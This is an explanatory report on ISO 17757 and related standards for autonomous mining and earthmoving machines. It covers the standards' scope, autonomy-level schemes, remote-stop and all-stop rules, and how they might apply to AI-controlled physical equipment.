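# Autonomy levels and remote-stop rules for earthmoving machines as a model for governing physically acting AI

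## What is ISO 17757, and which machines does it cover?

ISO 17757 is the international safety standard for earthmoving and mining machines that work without a driver at the controls. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published the first edition in 2017 and the current one in July 2019. The standard covers machines such as driverless haul trucks, and the radio network, maps, control room and site procedures they depend on.

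Mines have run autonomous trucks commercially since 2008. The industry therefore has written safety rules for very heavy machines that steer themselves and years of experience with them, both of which most of AI governance lacks. Anyone drafting rules for AI systems that control physical equipment can study how this industry defines autonomy, how people stop a machine from a distance and who has to watch it. It is harder to tell which of the rules still hold when engineers have trained the controlling software instead of writing it.

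### The machines and the system around them

Earthmoving machines dig, load, carry and push soil and rock. An excavator digs with a bucket on a jointed arm and swings round to empty it. A loader scoops up material with a front bucket and drives off with the load. A dozer pushes material with a blade. A haul truck carries material from the digging face to a crusher or dump. The biggest haul trucks are far larger than anything on a public road. The 930E, which Komatsu (2026) describes as the most widely deployed model in its autonomous fleet, carries 290 tonnes.

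Trucks went driverless first because they are expensive and repeat the same work all day, according to an ISO statement in International Mining's *ISO discusses its new standard for autonomy in mining*. Dan Roley, a former chair of the ISO committee on earthmoving machinery, expected dozers and loaders to follow.

A driverless truck needs much equipment that is not on the truck. Software in the control room assigns the truck to an excavator, and then to a dump. The on-board controller is a computer that turns position and sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. It works out the truck's position from satellite signals, with corrections from a fixed base station, and from an inertial unit that tracks turning and acceleration. It compares that position with a digital terrain map of the mine and follows a route along the haul road, while sensors such as radar or laser scanners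 check for obstacles ahead. A radio network carries assignments to the truck and positions back to the control room. A person there watches the fleet on a screen, handles whatever the software cannot resolve, and can stop the machines.

ISO's *Engins de terrassement et exploitation minière* (2019), the French version of ISO 17757, defines an "autonomous and semi-autonomous machine system" as the machine plus the supporting systems and infrastructure that allow it to run in autonomous mode. Its examples of infrastructure include communication networks, satellite base stations and physical barriers.

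This report uses two AI terms that the standard does not define. A *learned controller* is software that has learned, by fitting to data or by trial and error, how to turn sensor data into machine motion, whereas a conventional controller follows rules that engineers wrote. An *AI agent* is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out, here through a machine. A learned controller may do no more than fill a bucket. An agent told to clear a stockpile would decide which machine goes where and in what order, and might leave the motion to conventional controllers.

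### How large the fleets are

The research firm GlobalData counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including 3,843 in China, according to its *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). Its count a year earlier was 3,832, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025). Mining Technology reported that 2,090 of those earlier trucks were in China, 1,024 in Australia, 344 in Canada and 208 in Chile.

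The world fleet grew by about 48% in a year, with China adding 1,753 trucks and all other countries combined adding 99. China had only 562 trucks in July 2024.

These numbers include trucks that are "autonomous-ready", meaning a mine could run them without a driver but may not yet do so. In Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, GlobalData's head of mining research spoke of the number his firm had "identified" in China, so some of the rise there may also reflect better counting. According to the same article, autonomous machines made up 4.2% of all mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders, so most still have a driver.

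The amount of work the trucks have done is easier to establish than their number. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large autonomous truck in April 2026, at a gold mine in Nevada, and reported that its customers had moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes with the system since 2008. Mines can also convert trucks they already own. The Construction Index reported in November (*Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026) that a converted fleet of 78 trucks had moved more than 500 million tonnes at Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia.

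The technology is also spreading beyond mines. Komatsu and the software company TIER IV are developing autonomous driving for three dump truck models and aim to put them on quarry and construction sites in 2027, according to The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems* (2026). Rules developed for mines will have to work under harder conditions on construction sites, which change shape from week to week and often have more people on foot than haul roads do.

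### What is inside the scope and what is outside

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous versions of the earthmoving machines defined in a companion standard, ISO 6165, and to mobile mining machines used on the surface or underground. Many of its provisions can also be applied to other autonomous machines on a worksite.

ISO 17757 has only two categories of machine, based on how much of the work cycle a machine runs in *autonomous mode*. In this mode a machine performs all its safety-critical functions and all its digging or hauling functions, within a defined operation, without interaction from an operator. The operator may give it a destination but need not keep control along the way. An *autonomous machine* is one that its makers intend to run in this mode throughout its normal work cycle. A *semi-autonomous machine* does so for part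 of the cycle and needs a person's active control for the rest, as when a loader drives itself to the dump point but a person fills the bucket. The numbered levels of autonomy that writers often attribute to the standard come from a different document, ISO 7334.

ISO 17757 excludes remote control, in which a person drives the machine from somewhere else; ISO 15817 covers that. It also excludes what ISO calls function-specific automated features, which automate a single function while the operator keeps full control of the machine and sole responsibility for safe operation. ISO's examples are grade control (which holds a blade at the right height), automatic digging, anti-lock brakes and traction control.

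Neither exclusion applies when the remote control or automated feature is part of an autonomous system. Suppose a manufacturer trains a neural network to fill an excavator's bucket. If an operator in the cab can override it at any moment, the network is an automated feature and ISO 17757 does not apply. The standard does apply if the same network runs on an excavator that works alone. Because the scope depends on who is in control and not on how engineers made the software, it can include a machine with a learned controller even though the definitions contain nothing about learning.

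ISO 17757 is also limited to the hazards that autonomy adds, and only when people use the system as its makers intended. Other standards, chiefly ISO 20474 for earthmoving machines and ISO 19296 for underground mining machines, cover ordinary machine hazards such as a rollover or a crushed hand.

### A type-C standard and what it rests on

ISO standards are voluntary, so a mine or manufacturer has to follow one only where a law, regulator or contract requires it.

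ISO sorts its machine-safety standards into three types. Type-A standards give basic principles for all machinery. Type-B standards deal with one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. Type-C standards give detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines. ISO 17757 is a type-C standard. Where its requirements differ from those of a type-A or type-B standard, ISO 17757 takes precedence for machines designed and built to it. The general standards apply to anything it leaves open.

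ISO 17757 builds on ISO 12100, the type-A standard on risk assessment and risk reduction. Under ISO 12100, the designer first defines the limits of the machine (what it is for, where it will work and who will be near it). The designer then lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from assembly to scrapping, and estimates each risk from how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. If a risk is too high, the designer has to reduce it in a set order, first by changing the design to remove the hazard, then by adding guards and protective devices, and finally by providing warnings and instructions for whatever risk remains. The designer then assesses the risk again.

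Clause 4.1 of ISO 17757 requires anyone who claims to meet the standard to follow this risk assessment process. The assessment must cover the whole autonomous system, every identified risk must be reduced to an acceptable level, and the results must be recorded in writing. The clause sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable", so much of a site's safety depends on how well its own supplier or operator carries out the assessment.

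The same clause requires safety-related parts of a control system to meet "appropriate" functional-safety requirements, and cites ISO 13849, ISO 19014, IEC 62061 and IEC 61508 as examples. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as applying the brakes when a stop signal arrives.

ISO 13849 grades this with a *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a band for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, where a dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to act when somebody needs it. For level d the band is

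10⁻⁷ ≤ probability of dangerous failure per hour < 10⁻⁶,

which means between one failure in a million hours and one in ten million. Level e is ten times stricter. The number alone does not earn the level, because the designer must also show a suitable structure (for instance two independent channels, so that one fault cannot disable the function), self-diagnosis and protection against a single cause knocking out both channels.

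The required level depends on how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. A hazard that could cause serious injury, with little chance of escape, requires level d if exposure is rare and level e if it is frequent.

A mine with 50 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulates 300,000 truck-hours annually. If each truck has one stop function at level d, a rough calculation gives one dangerous failure across the fleet about every three years at the weak end of the band, or about every 33 years at the strong end. Such a failure can cause an accident only if somebody needs the stop while it is broken.

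The ISO 19014 series adapts the idea to earthmoving machines under the name "machine performance level". According to iTeh's *ISO/TC 127/SC 2/WG 24*, engineers first determine the level a control system requires and then evaluate the level it achieves, whether its parts are electronic, hydraulic or mechanical.

All of these grades measure only whether a function fails to work as its designers specified. If a camera system with no fault mistakes a kneeling worker for a rock, that does not count as a failure. This omission matters little for conventional stop circuits, but such errors may be the main danger with a learned controller.

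### What the clauses cover

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019) has seventeen clauses and nine annexes across 47 pages, and ISO sells it for 181 Swiss francs. The free previews end at clause 4.6.2, on braking, so the later clauses are public mainly as titles. Those titles show that much of the document concerns the site and its people.

Clause 4 deals mostly with the machine: stop systems, warning lights and alarms, fire protection, access ladders, braking, steering and electrical power. Some provisions are specific, such as the recommendation of a flashing blue light for autonomous mode and a flashing green light for manual.

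Clauses 5 to 9 cover positioning and orientation, the digital terrain map, perception, navigation and the task planner. The perception clause lists four kinds of failure: the system detects an object late or not at all, detects one that does not exist, puts a real object in the wrong place, or misclassifies it. The list also applies to trained vision systems, which can fail in all four ways, but the requirements that follow it fill only about a page.

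From clause 10 on, the standard deals mostly with the site. Clause 10 covers communications and networks, including cybersecurity and safety messages. Clause 11 covers the supervisor system in the control room, and clause 12 covers access to the *autonomous operating zone*, the designated area where machines may run in autonomous mode. Clauses 13 and 14 cover operating procedures, incident records, commissioning, training and the control of operational hazards. The last three clauses cover verification, conformity assessment and information for users.

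All nine annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance but impose no requirements. They contain important material, including the fuller treatment of risk management, access control systems, change management and supervision. A supplier could depart from any of this guidance and still conform to the standard.

### Where the standard came from

Much of the thinking began in Western Australia, where iron ore companies adopted driverless trucks early and the state's 1994 mining law did not specifically cover them. *Autonomous safety code a world first* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) describes how the department, then the state's regulator, spent 18 months developing a code of practice with equipment manufacturers, mining companies and technology experts. The state's mines minister approved the code in September 2015. In September 2014, while the code was being drafted, the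 ISO technical committee on autonomous mining systems met in Perth, and the draft was a key part of the discussion.

The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) is a code of practice with more legal weight than an ISO standard. An inspector may refer to it when ordering a mine to improve or to stop. A mine may still use another method, such as an industry standard, if it gives equal or better protection, according to the code's text in NRSPP's *Basis for code of practice*.

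The Department of Mines and Petroleum announced in *DMP code to guide global safety* that an industry body, now the Global Mining Guidelines Group, had decided after a meeting in Tucson to base its worldwide guidelines on the department's code. That work led to the group's *Guideline for the Implementation of Autonomous Systems in Mining* (2019). ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the first edition of ISO 17757, credited its mining input to the same industry body and to the Western Australian working group.

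The code, the guideline and the standard share many of their sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be. They also draw mainly on experience from large, well-organised surface mines, many of them Australian. About two thirds of the trucks in GlobalData's count are now in China, and the count does not show how many conform to ISO 17757.

The 2019 edition came only two years after the first, this time in collaboration with ISO's mining committee. ISO lists five main changes:

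- requirements for electromagnetic compatibility, so that electrical interference does not disturb the machine or its safety functions;
- brake and steering tests adapted to autonomous operation;
- information on possible restrictions on radio equipment;
- more information on cybersecurity;
- an example of a form for showing conformity with each requirement.

None of the five deals with learning. The clause titles also changed a little. Two successive subclauses, both titled "Communication security" in the 2017 edition, became "Communication integrity" and "Cyber security" in 2019.

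### Has a revision begun?

ISO 17757 has apparently not been revised since July 2019. A slide in *International activities*, by the safety researcher Burgess-Limerick (2020), shows that the working group was collecting ideas for changes in October 2020. But ISO completed a review in 2024 and confirmed the 2019 text unchanged. ISO's page for the standard lists that edition as current and shows no project to replace it. According to the subcommittee's page at ISO, the group responsible for autonomous machine safety still exists, and a Western Australian automation group still has a formal link to the work.

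New work is going into separate documents. The more advanced of these is ISO/CD 6135, a committee draft on the "safety of the intended functionality" of earth-moving machinery. It addresses a danger that performance levels do not cover, which is that a system with no fault may still not be good enough for the situation, like the camera that mistakes a worker for a rock. The draft leaves faults to ISO 19014 and sets out principles for design, testing and monitoring in use. It could cover a controller that engineers trained in advance and then froze, but it excludes machines that keep learning after development, such as those whose controllers adjust themselves on site.

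The second draft, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (ISO/WD 25366), is at an earlier stage. It proposes using methods from human-factors research, the study of how people perform at work, to verify automated control systems that replace or enhance an operator's performance. Its abstract describes these systems as "indeterminate". Both drafts apply to levels 1 to 5 of ISO 7334, a scale that ISO 17757 does not contain.

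## How are degrees of autonomy classified, and do the safety rules depend on them?

ISO 17757 sorts machines into its two classes and sets safety requirements. ISO 7334, first published in March 2025, defines the numbered levels but sets no requirements. ISO 17757 therefore has no "level 4", although a mine could buy a truck that conforms to ISO 17757 and has a level 4 feature as defined in ISO 7334.

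### Classes and modes in ISO 17757

The two classes, autonomous and semi-autonomous, describe what a machine's makers intend it to do over a normal work cycle. A person standing near the machine also needs to know who is controlling it at that moment, which ISO 17757 describes using modes.

ISO (2019) distinguishes four modes: autonomous, remote-control, manual and approach. In manual mode, an operator controls the machine, watches its surroundings and is responsible for using all its controls safely. In approach mode, people can walk up to the machine and climb aboard, because it will not move until somebody on board acts. The machine must show which mode it is in, and people must be able to recognise any indicator from a safe distance.

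The mode also affects how much of the standard applies. ISO uses the abbreviation ASAM for the machines it regulates, which are autonomous machines and semi-autonomous machines running in autonomous mode. A semi-autonomous loader is not an ASAM while a driver is operating it. A function-specific automated feature alone does not make a machine an ASAM.

### What ISO 7334 puts a number on

ISO 7334 first defines a *function* as the real-time regulation of movement about or along one axis, such as steering, braking, raising the boom or curling the bucket. A *dynamic operating task* is work the machine performs with one or more functions. Digging a trench and loading a truck are tasks, but curling the bucket is not. Incidental activities such as fuelling and repositioning can also count as tasks.

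A *use case* is a collection of tasks within one application (such as mining or road construction) and one operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the machine or feature. ISO's examples for a dozer are dozing, ripping and travel. The autonomy level applies to the use case and to the *feature*, the functionality that carries it out, so a machine with several features can have several levels.

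ISO 7334 also separates three operational domains. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a feature is designed for, such as gravel roads and visibility above 100 metres for a truck. The *target operational domain* is the set of conditions the machine can expect to meet on the site, which at a mine might include thick fog on some winter mornings. The *current operational domain* is the set of conditions around the machine at this moment. If the mine compares its own weather with the manufacturer's limits, it can discover the fog problem before it buys the truck. When visibility falls to 60 metres one morning, the truck or somebody watching it has to notice and respond.

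ISO calls that response *fallback*. It brings the machine to the minimum risk condition, an operating state in which risk is acceptable. Fallback can mean stopping, but it can also include continuing the task once the machine or operator has dealt with the hazard.

The last element of the classification is the human role. In ISO 7334, an *operator* is an authorised person who performs all or part of the use case and the fallback, on board or remotely. A *supervisor* oversees an autonomous system, controls the machine only indirectly and does not perform the fallback. ISO 17757 uses "operator" more broadly, for the person who controls and is responsible for the operation of the machine and its supporting system. A control-room worker who watches twenty driverless trucks is therefore an operator in ISO 17757 but a supervisor in ISO 7334.

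### The levels, and why the car scheme cannot fill the gaps

ISO defines each level by the roles of the operator and the automated operating system in performing the work and the fallback. The automated operating system is the hardware and software that moves the machine automatically, and it can include equipment on the site or in the cloud.

The table that spells out each level is on sale with the rest of the document, which costs ISO's customers 100 Swiss francs. The free preview ends on the page before the table, and there seems to be no reliable public account of it. The public material still gives an outline:

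- The numbering reaches 5, because ISO's working draft on human-factors verification covers systems from level 1 to level 5.
- At levels 1 to 3 the operator has the ultimate responsibility for safe operation, even when a feature helps to mitigate a hazard.
- A level 4 feature can perform the fallback itself. In ISO's example, a truck on a haul road has a system failure, drives itself off the active road and only then stops.
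- ISO distinguishes *automation*, which involves operator interaction, from *autonomy*, which involves none and only limited interaction from a supervisor.

The line between automation and autonomy therefore most likely falls between levels 3 and 4. The public material does not show how levels 1, 2 and 3 differ, or what level 5 adds to level 4.

Readers may look to fill these gaps from SAE J3016, the car industry's scheme, which has much in common with ISO 7334. Both have levels up to 5, and ISO adapted its wording for the target and current operational domains from a standard on automated driving. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) explains that J3016's levels apply to a driving automation system, correcting the misunderstanding that they apply to the whole vehicle. The same misunderstanding could easily arise with ISO 7334.

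But the schemes appear to differ at level 3. For cars, the 2021 paper assigns full responsibility to the driver at levels 1 and 2, suggests shared responsibility at level 3, and assigns the driver no responsibility at levels 4 and 5. It calls level 3 "rather confusing" and accepts it only as a transitional step. ISO 7334 leaves ultimate responsibility with the operator at level 3. Applying the car scheme to ISO 7334's level 3 would shift part of the blame for an accident from the operator to the supplier.

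Level 5 may differ too. In J3016, a level 5 system can drive wherever a human driver could. A use case in ISO 7334 always falls within an operational design domain, so an excavator probably could not have a level 5 feature in that unlimited sense.

### Rival schemes for the same machines

The Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM), a North American trade group with more than 1,100 member companies, has its own scale. Its *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* (2025) came out about six weeks after ISO 7334. The levels also run up to 5, starting from 0 for a fully manual machine. At level 3 an operator actively supervises the machine, at level 4 the supervision is passive, and at level 5 the machine needs no supervision to complete its task.

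AEM gives the autonomous haul truck as an example of level 5, whereas ISO's haul-road example is at level 4. Mines watch their driverless trucks from a control room, which fits AEM's description of level 4 better. AEM also places remote operation of an excavator at level 3, although a person may be commanding every movement and ISO 17757 treats remote control separately.

The bottom of the scale has a similar problem. In AEM's *Guidance Document Clears Up Ambiguity Around Non-Road Equipment Autonomy*, the construction example for level 1 is a cab display that shows the operator where the machine is and how much material to cut or fill, while the operator keeps full control. The display does not regulate any movement, so it would not automate a function as ISO 7334 defines it.

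TRL's *Connected Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework V1.1a*, a British framework for construction machinery, breaks work into a loop of observing, understanding, deciding and acting, and gives each stage its own levels instead of relying on a single number. An excavator that finds buried pipes by itself but leaves every decision to a person would score high on observing and low on deciding. These separate scores are more informative than an overall level 2, but harder to write into a contract. The idea of levels for this industry is older than any of these documents. Morikawa and Otsuki worked on one such system for Japanese earthworks in *Study on the level concept of autonomous construction in mechanized construction* (2020), when limited automation of excavators, bulldozers and rollers was already under way there.

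### One excavator, several levels

Imagine an excavator with three features, which its owner uses on the same day.

When an operator cuts a slope with grade assist, the operator pulls the arm in and the software raises or lowers the boom so that the bucket follows the planned surface. The software controls only that one function, and the operator does everything else, including watching for people and stopping the machine if something goes wrong.

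When the operator switches to automatic digging, the software moves the boom, arm and bucket through the whole dig. The operator stays in the cab with overall control and remains the fallback, taking over if the bucket hits a cable.

In the afternoon the operator leaves and the excavator loads trucks alone. It digs, swings, empties the bucket and waits for the next truck. If it can no longer detect the truck, it has to reach a minimum risk condition without human help, perhaps by lowering the bucket to the ground and stopping. A supervisor oversees it from the site office.

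| Feature | ISO 17757 | ISO 7334 | AEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade assist | Function-specific feature | Between 1 and 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Automatic digging, operator in the cab | Function-specific feature | Between 1 and 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Unattended truck loading | Autonomous mode | 4 or 5 | 4 |

These entries apply the published definitions to an imaginary machine, and a manufacturer might argue for different ones. When the machine goes from grade assist to automatic digging, the software takes over most of the work, but the ISO 17757 category stays the same until the operator leaves.

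Under ISO 17757, the excavator is semi-autonomous if somebody has to climb in and move it along the face after every few trucks. Under ISO 7334, its level depends on which tasks the manufacturer includes in the use case. If "truck loading" includes repositioning, the level presumably falls because an operator does part of the work, but truck loading can keep its level 4 if repositioning is a separate use case. A buyer comparing two machines by level should first check that both manufacturers include the same tasks in the use case.

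### Do the requirements change with the level?

ISO 7334 does not tie safety rules to degrees of autonomy, because its scope excludes requirements. It is intended as a framework for other documents that set requirements, so safety rules depend on the degrees of autonomy it defines only if those documents use them.

ISO 17757 sets the same general requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines. Every machine must have a means of halting it from a safe distance. Other requirements depend on the equipment or the risk. A system with a remote supervisor station must have an all-stop, and it also needs a separate remote stop if the risk assessment shows that one is necessary. Requirements for an on-board operator do not apply to a machine without an operator's station. None of these rules becomes stricter as the machine becomes more autonomous.

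The draft standard on functional safety, ISO 19014-5, takes a similar approach. Its tables set out the performance level required for each common function on each type of machine. They are organized this way because a haul truck whose steering fails leaves the road whether a person or a computer gave the command. The degree of autonomy can still affect the risk, because a driver on board might brake in time but could also be hurt. A risk assessment can take account of both effects, whereas a rule that simply tightened with each level of autonomy could not.

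The only distinction in autonomy that changes the safety rules is between an automated feature under an operator's control and a machine in autonomous mode. This gives suppliers a reason to keep their products in the first category. A company could sell a learned digging system that does all the work, yet stay outside ISO 17757 by keeping a person in the cab who is nominally in charge. Other machine-safety standards would still apply, but the extra rules for autonomy would not.

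By its March 2025 meeting in Hamburg, ISO's earthmoving committee had finished the vocabulary in ISO 7334 but had not settled the requirements for autonomous machines in ISO 17757, according to 建設機械施工's Japanese report on the meeting, *ISO/TC 127ドイツ（ハンブルク市）国際総会報告* (2025). The committee dissolved the ISO 7334 group, which had completed its work, and ISO published the document on 28 March. The ISO 17757 group had stalled because confirming the requirements was taking a long time. At the same meeting, the committee temporarily withdrew all five parts of ISO 19014, partly because an automatic cancellation deadline was close, and planned to resubmit the drafts.

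### Is a person with a remote stop an operator?

ISO 7334's distinction between operators and supervisors is hard to apply to someone with a stop button, because a note to the definition counts as an operator anyone "capable of causing the machine to achieve the minimum risk condition".

A surveyor may carry a remote stop, the portable device that halts every autonomous machine within range. If pressing it brings a nearby excavator to a minimum risk condition, the note makes the surveyor an operator, even if he or she has never run an excavator. A control-room supervisor can use an all-stop to halt every machine under his or her supervision, but by definition a supervisor does not perform the fallback. Read literally, the note could therefore leave a mine without supervisors if all of them have an all-stop.

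Whether halting a machine completes the fallback is a poor basis for assigning responsibility, because the answer depends on the machine and where it stops. ISO's level 4 truck leaves the haul road before it stops, which suggests that a truck halted in the middle of an active road has not yet reached an acceptable risk. A surveyor who halts it there has prevented one accident but has not completed the fallback. An excavator halted with its bucket on the ground, though, is probably in a minimum risk condition, so halting it would complete the fallback. The same surveyor would then count as an operator next to the excavator but not on the haul road.

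It makes more sense to read the note in light of the definition, which says an operator performs all or part of the use case as well as the fallback. The surveyor can stop machines but has no job of running or watching them, so he or she fits another ISO 7334 category, the *co-worker*, an authorised person who works near a machine and knows its hazards. ISO 17757 supports this reading. It says "a person" triggers the remote stop, but requires an operator to intervene before the machine can move again.

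The definition of "operator" matters because ISO 7334 attaches duties to the term. It assumes that an operator is trained, qualified and authorised, and at levels 1 to 3 it gives that person ultimate responsibility for safety. If everyone with a stop device were an operator, a company could claim that somebody was always present to perform the fallback, even if the nearest such person was a surveyor who was not watching the machine. A certification rule for AI-controlled machines could prevent this by stating that the power to stop a machine does not bring a duty to watch it.

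### Levels for AI agents

AI researchers have devised their own levels of autonomy, mostly for software agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compiles such schemes and sorts them by whether they measure how well the agent performs tasks, what role it plays towards the user, or what role the user plays.

The schemes based on the user's role come closest to ISO 7334. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the user's role. An *operator* directs all the agent's actions, and a *collaborator* plans and acts with the agent. A *consultant* gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* steps in only when the agent needs consent for a risky action or cannot get past an obstacle. An *observer*, at the highest level, can only monitor, according to the summary in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026),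 which adopts the scheme. Leaving a worksite machine with only an observer would breach ISO 17757, which requires that somebody be able to halt the machine.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy level separately from its capability and its environment. Separating level from capability fits heavy machines well, since the owner of the imaginary excavator may still keep an operator in the cab even if it could load trucks alone. Separating level from environment is less helpful for certification, because an unattended excavator in a fenced quarry has the same user role as one beside a public footpath. ISO 7334 at least ties each use case to an operational design domain.

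Feng and colleagues also suggest *autonomy certificates* to govern how agents behave, alone or in groups. For an earthmoving machine, a certificate that gave only a level would be nearly useless. It would also have to name the use case, the operational design domain and whoever performs the fallback, and it would have to be reviewed whenever one of these changed.

Newer schemes add some of the factors that a user's role leaves out. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts SAE J3016 to office and business software, with levels that depend partly on how critical an action is. At level 3, the system carries out actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision. At level 4, it also carries out highly critical actions, within a bounded domain. The model replaces fallback with rolling the system back to a stable state. This works well when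 an agent has changed a database, but the damage can't be rolled back when an excavator has cut through a gas main, so for physical machines the fallback has to work before the harm occurs.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy separately from permission to act. Its levels rise from A0, where the agent only observes, to A3, where it acts on its own within set limits. At A4 it can also delegate limited authority to other agents. The separation suits a mine, where a truck may drive itself on every haul road but have no permission to enter the blasting area. The machine scales do not cover the kind of authority described by A4. If an AI agent took over the dispatcher's job and told each truck where to go, the division of labour on each truck could stay the same, and so could its ISO 7334 level, which would not reflect the agent's power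 over the whole fleet.

*ARC* (2026) ties autonomy levels to requirements more closely than the other schemes do. It is a compliance architecture for robots, unrelated to the TrustX framework of the same abbreviation. Its permits have five dimensions, including autonomy, rated from A0 to A5, and contact with people. A robot that physically assists someone cannot go above A2 and needs live supervision, however capable it is. *ARC* also limits the autonomy of systems whose behaviour may drift between validations, and it provides no route to conformity for A5, which is open autonomy without supervision or limits.

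Under *ARC*, if a robot stops meeting its permit conditions, its permit is suspended and its autonomy drops by one level, without a human decision. For a large machine, the suspension matters more than the drop, because a lower level gives more of the work to a person, and at night there may be nobody on site to do it. The machine would have to stay halted until someone arrived who could take on that role.

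### What a level leaves out

Autonomy levels describe how work is divided between operator and machine. They don't measure how much damage a machine can do, how good its controller is or how quickly things can go wrong. A small roller and a 290-tonne truck can both have level 4 features. A hand-coded controller and a trained one get the same level if they divide the work with the operator in the same way. ISO 7334 defines an "indeterminate control system", one with uncertain outputs, but bases its levels on the roles of operator and system. AEM's lower levels depend on whether the machine manages more or less than half of the functions, a count that gives the brakes and the bucket curl equal weight.

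Speed is the most serious omission, because a machine can move too fast for its operator to do their part in the division of labour. An excavator that swings at ten revolutions a minute turns 60 degrees a second. ISO 7334 would give ultimate responsibility to an operator watching it dig automatically, but if that operator needs a second and a half to notice a person and react, the bucket will already have swung through a quarter of a circle.

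The purpose of levels is to assign responsibility, which is worth doing. A level makes the supplier and the site agree, before an accident, on who performs the fallback. Without that agreement, each can assume that the other is responsible. The level also shows whom the site has to train. Hazard, competence and speed can go into the risk assessment instead, which ISO 17757 already requires.

That defence works as long as nobody treats the level as a measure of danger. The TrustX framework comes close to doing so when it calls for more rigorous controls at each higher level. But with heavy machines, a level 3 feature with a bored operator may well be more dangerous than a level 4 feature that reliably stops by itself in an area without people. A certifier would do better to use the level to decide which evidence to require. At levels 1 to 3, that would be a test showing that a real operator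 can take over in time, and at level 4 and above, a test showing that the machine reaches its minimum risk condition without an operator.

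## What must the stop functions do, and how far does a machine travel before it stops?

A driverless truck keeps moving for a while after somebody decides to stop it. The person has to press a button, a radio network carries the command to the truck, a receiver passes it to the brake controls, and the brakes then need distance to stop the truck. These steps make up the *stop chain*. ISO 17757 sets requirements for the two ends of the chain, the stop function and the brakes. Its clause on stop systems contains only recommendations for the delay in between, although at haul-road speeds a long delay can add more distance than the braking.

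### What clause 4.2 requires

Clause 4.2 requires every machine to have a means of stopping it from a safe distance. This must bring the machine to the *halted state*, in which all motion has stopped and the machine can't move again until an operator acts. A truck queuing at an excavator is stationary but not halted, because it will drive forward by itself when its turn comes.

The same applies to the all-stop at a remote supervisor station and to the separate remote stop. If the risk assessment calls for a remote stop, it also determines the range the device must cover. The supplier may make the remote stop halt every machine in the zone. Caterpillar's *Safely boosting your bottom line* describes one version, a device called an A-stop that people carry.

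The 2017 edition of the ISO standard defined the all-stop as a system that halts every machine in the autonomous operating zone, but clause 4.2.2 required it to stop only the machines under the operator's control. The 2019 edition removed this mismatch by changing the definition to cover only the machines that the operator supervises.

This makes a difference when two operators share a zone. Suppose 40 trucks run in one pit and each operator watches 20. Under the old definition, one press of the all-stop halts all 40. Under the current one, 20 trucks keep driving, and one of them may be heading for the person the operator wanted to protect. The current definition limits the stop to the trucks the operator is responsible for, but the old one fit the danger better because a person on the haul road is at risk from every truck nearby. A remote stop can halt the other operator's trucks too, because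 it works by range or by zone. A certifier should ask what the other operator's trucks do after an all-stop, and how the all-stop's reach changes when one operator hands trucks over to another.

Clause 4.2 does not specify where the operator must be when restarting a halted machine, or require the operator to check that whoever pressed the stop button is out of the way.

### How this compares with an ordinary emergency stop

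ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out how the emergency stop, the red button on a factory machine, must behave. A single human action must be enough to trigger it. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression. It must stay active until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine.

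Clause 4.2 of ISO 17757 has a similar restart rule, but it does not state that a stop command overrides the navigation system or the task planner, and ISO 13850 is not among the standard's normative references. A certifier still has good grounds for requiring this override, because general machine-safety standards apply to whatever ISO 17757 leaves open. The requirement matters more when the controller is an AI system. A stop command should act on the brakes whatever the controller is planning, rather than reach the controller as another input to weigh.

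ISO 13850 also requires designers to make the emergency stop safe enough that nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing the button. This is hard to achieve for a fleet, because an all-stop halts trucks wherever they are, and some places are unsafe to stop in.

The general standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, but ISO 17757 has no such exemption. The stricter rule is better for heavy machines because people can't improvise a stop during an emergency, and they don't have to use one that is already there.

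Under ISO 13850 the emergency stop only complements other safeguards, and a manufacturer may not use it to replace them. A supplier whose trucks detect people poorly therefore can't make up for that with an all-stop.

Malm, Pakkala and Heikkilä (2023), in *Autonomous mobile machines in mines using 5G enabled operational safety principles*, explain that a wireless control station may have an emergency stop but must not be the only way to trigger one, and that users must not confuse active devices with inactive ones. A remote stop that works only within a set range could cause the same confusion, because its button looks the same when it is out of range. The device therefore needs some way to warn the person carrying it.

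Engineers also sort stops by what happens to the machine's power. The scheme comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's counterpart for electrical technology, whose *Safety of machinery* (2016) is better known as IEC 60204-1. Malm and colleagues summarise its three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the machine's actuators immediately.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts it.
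- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 allows a quick restart but is not safe without additional measures, such as sensors that trigger a category 0 stop if they detect movement.

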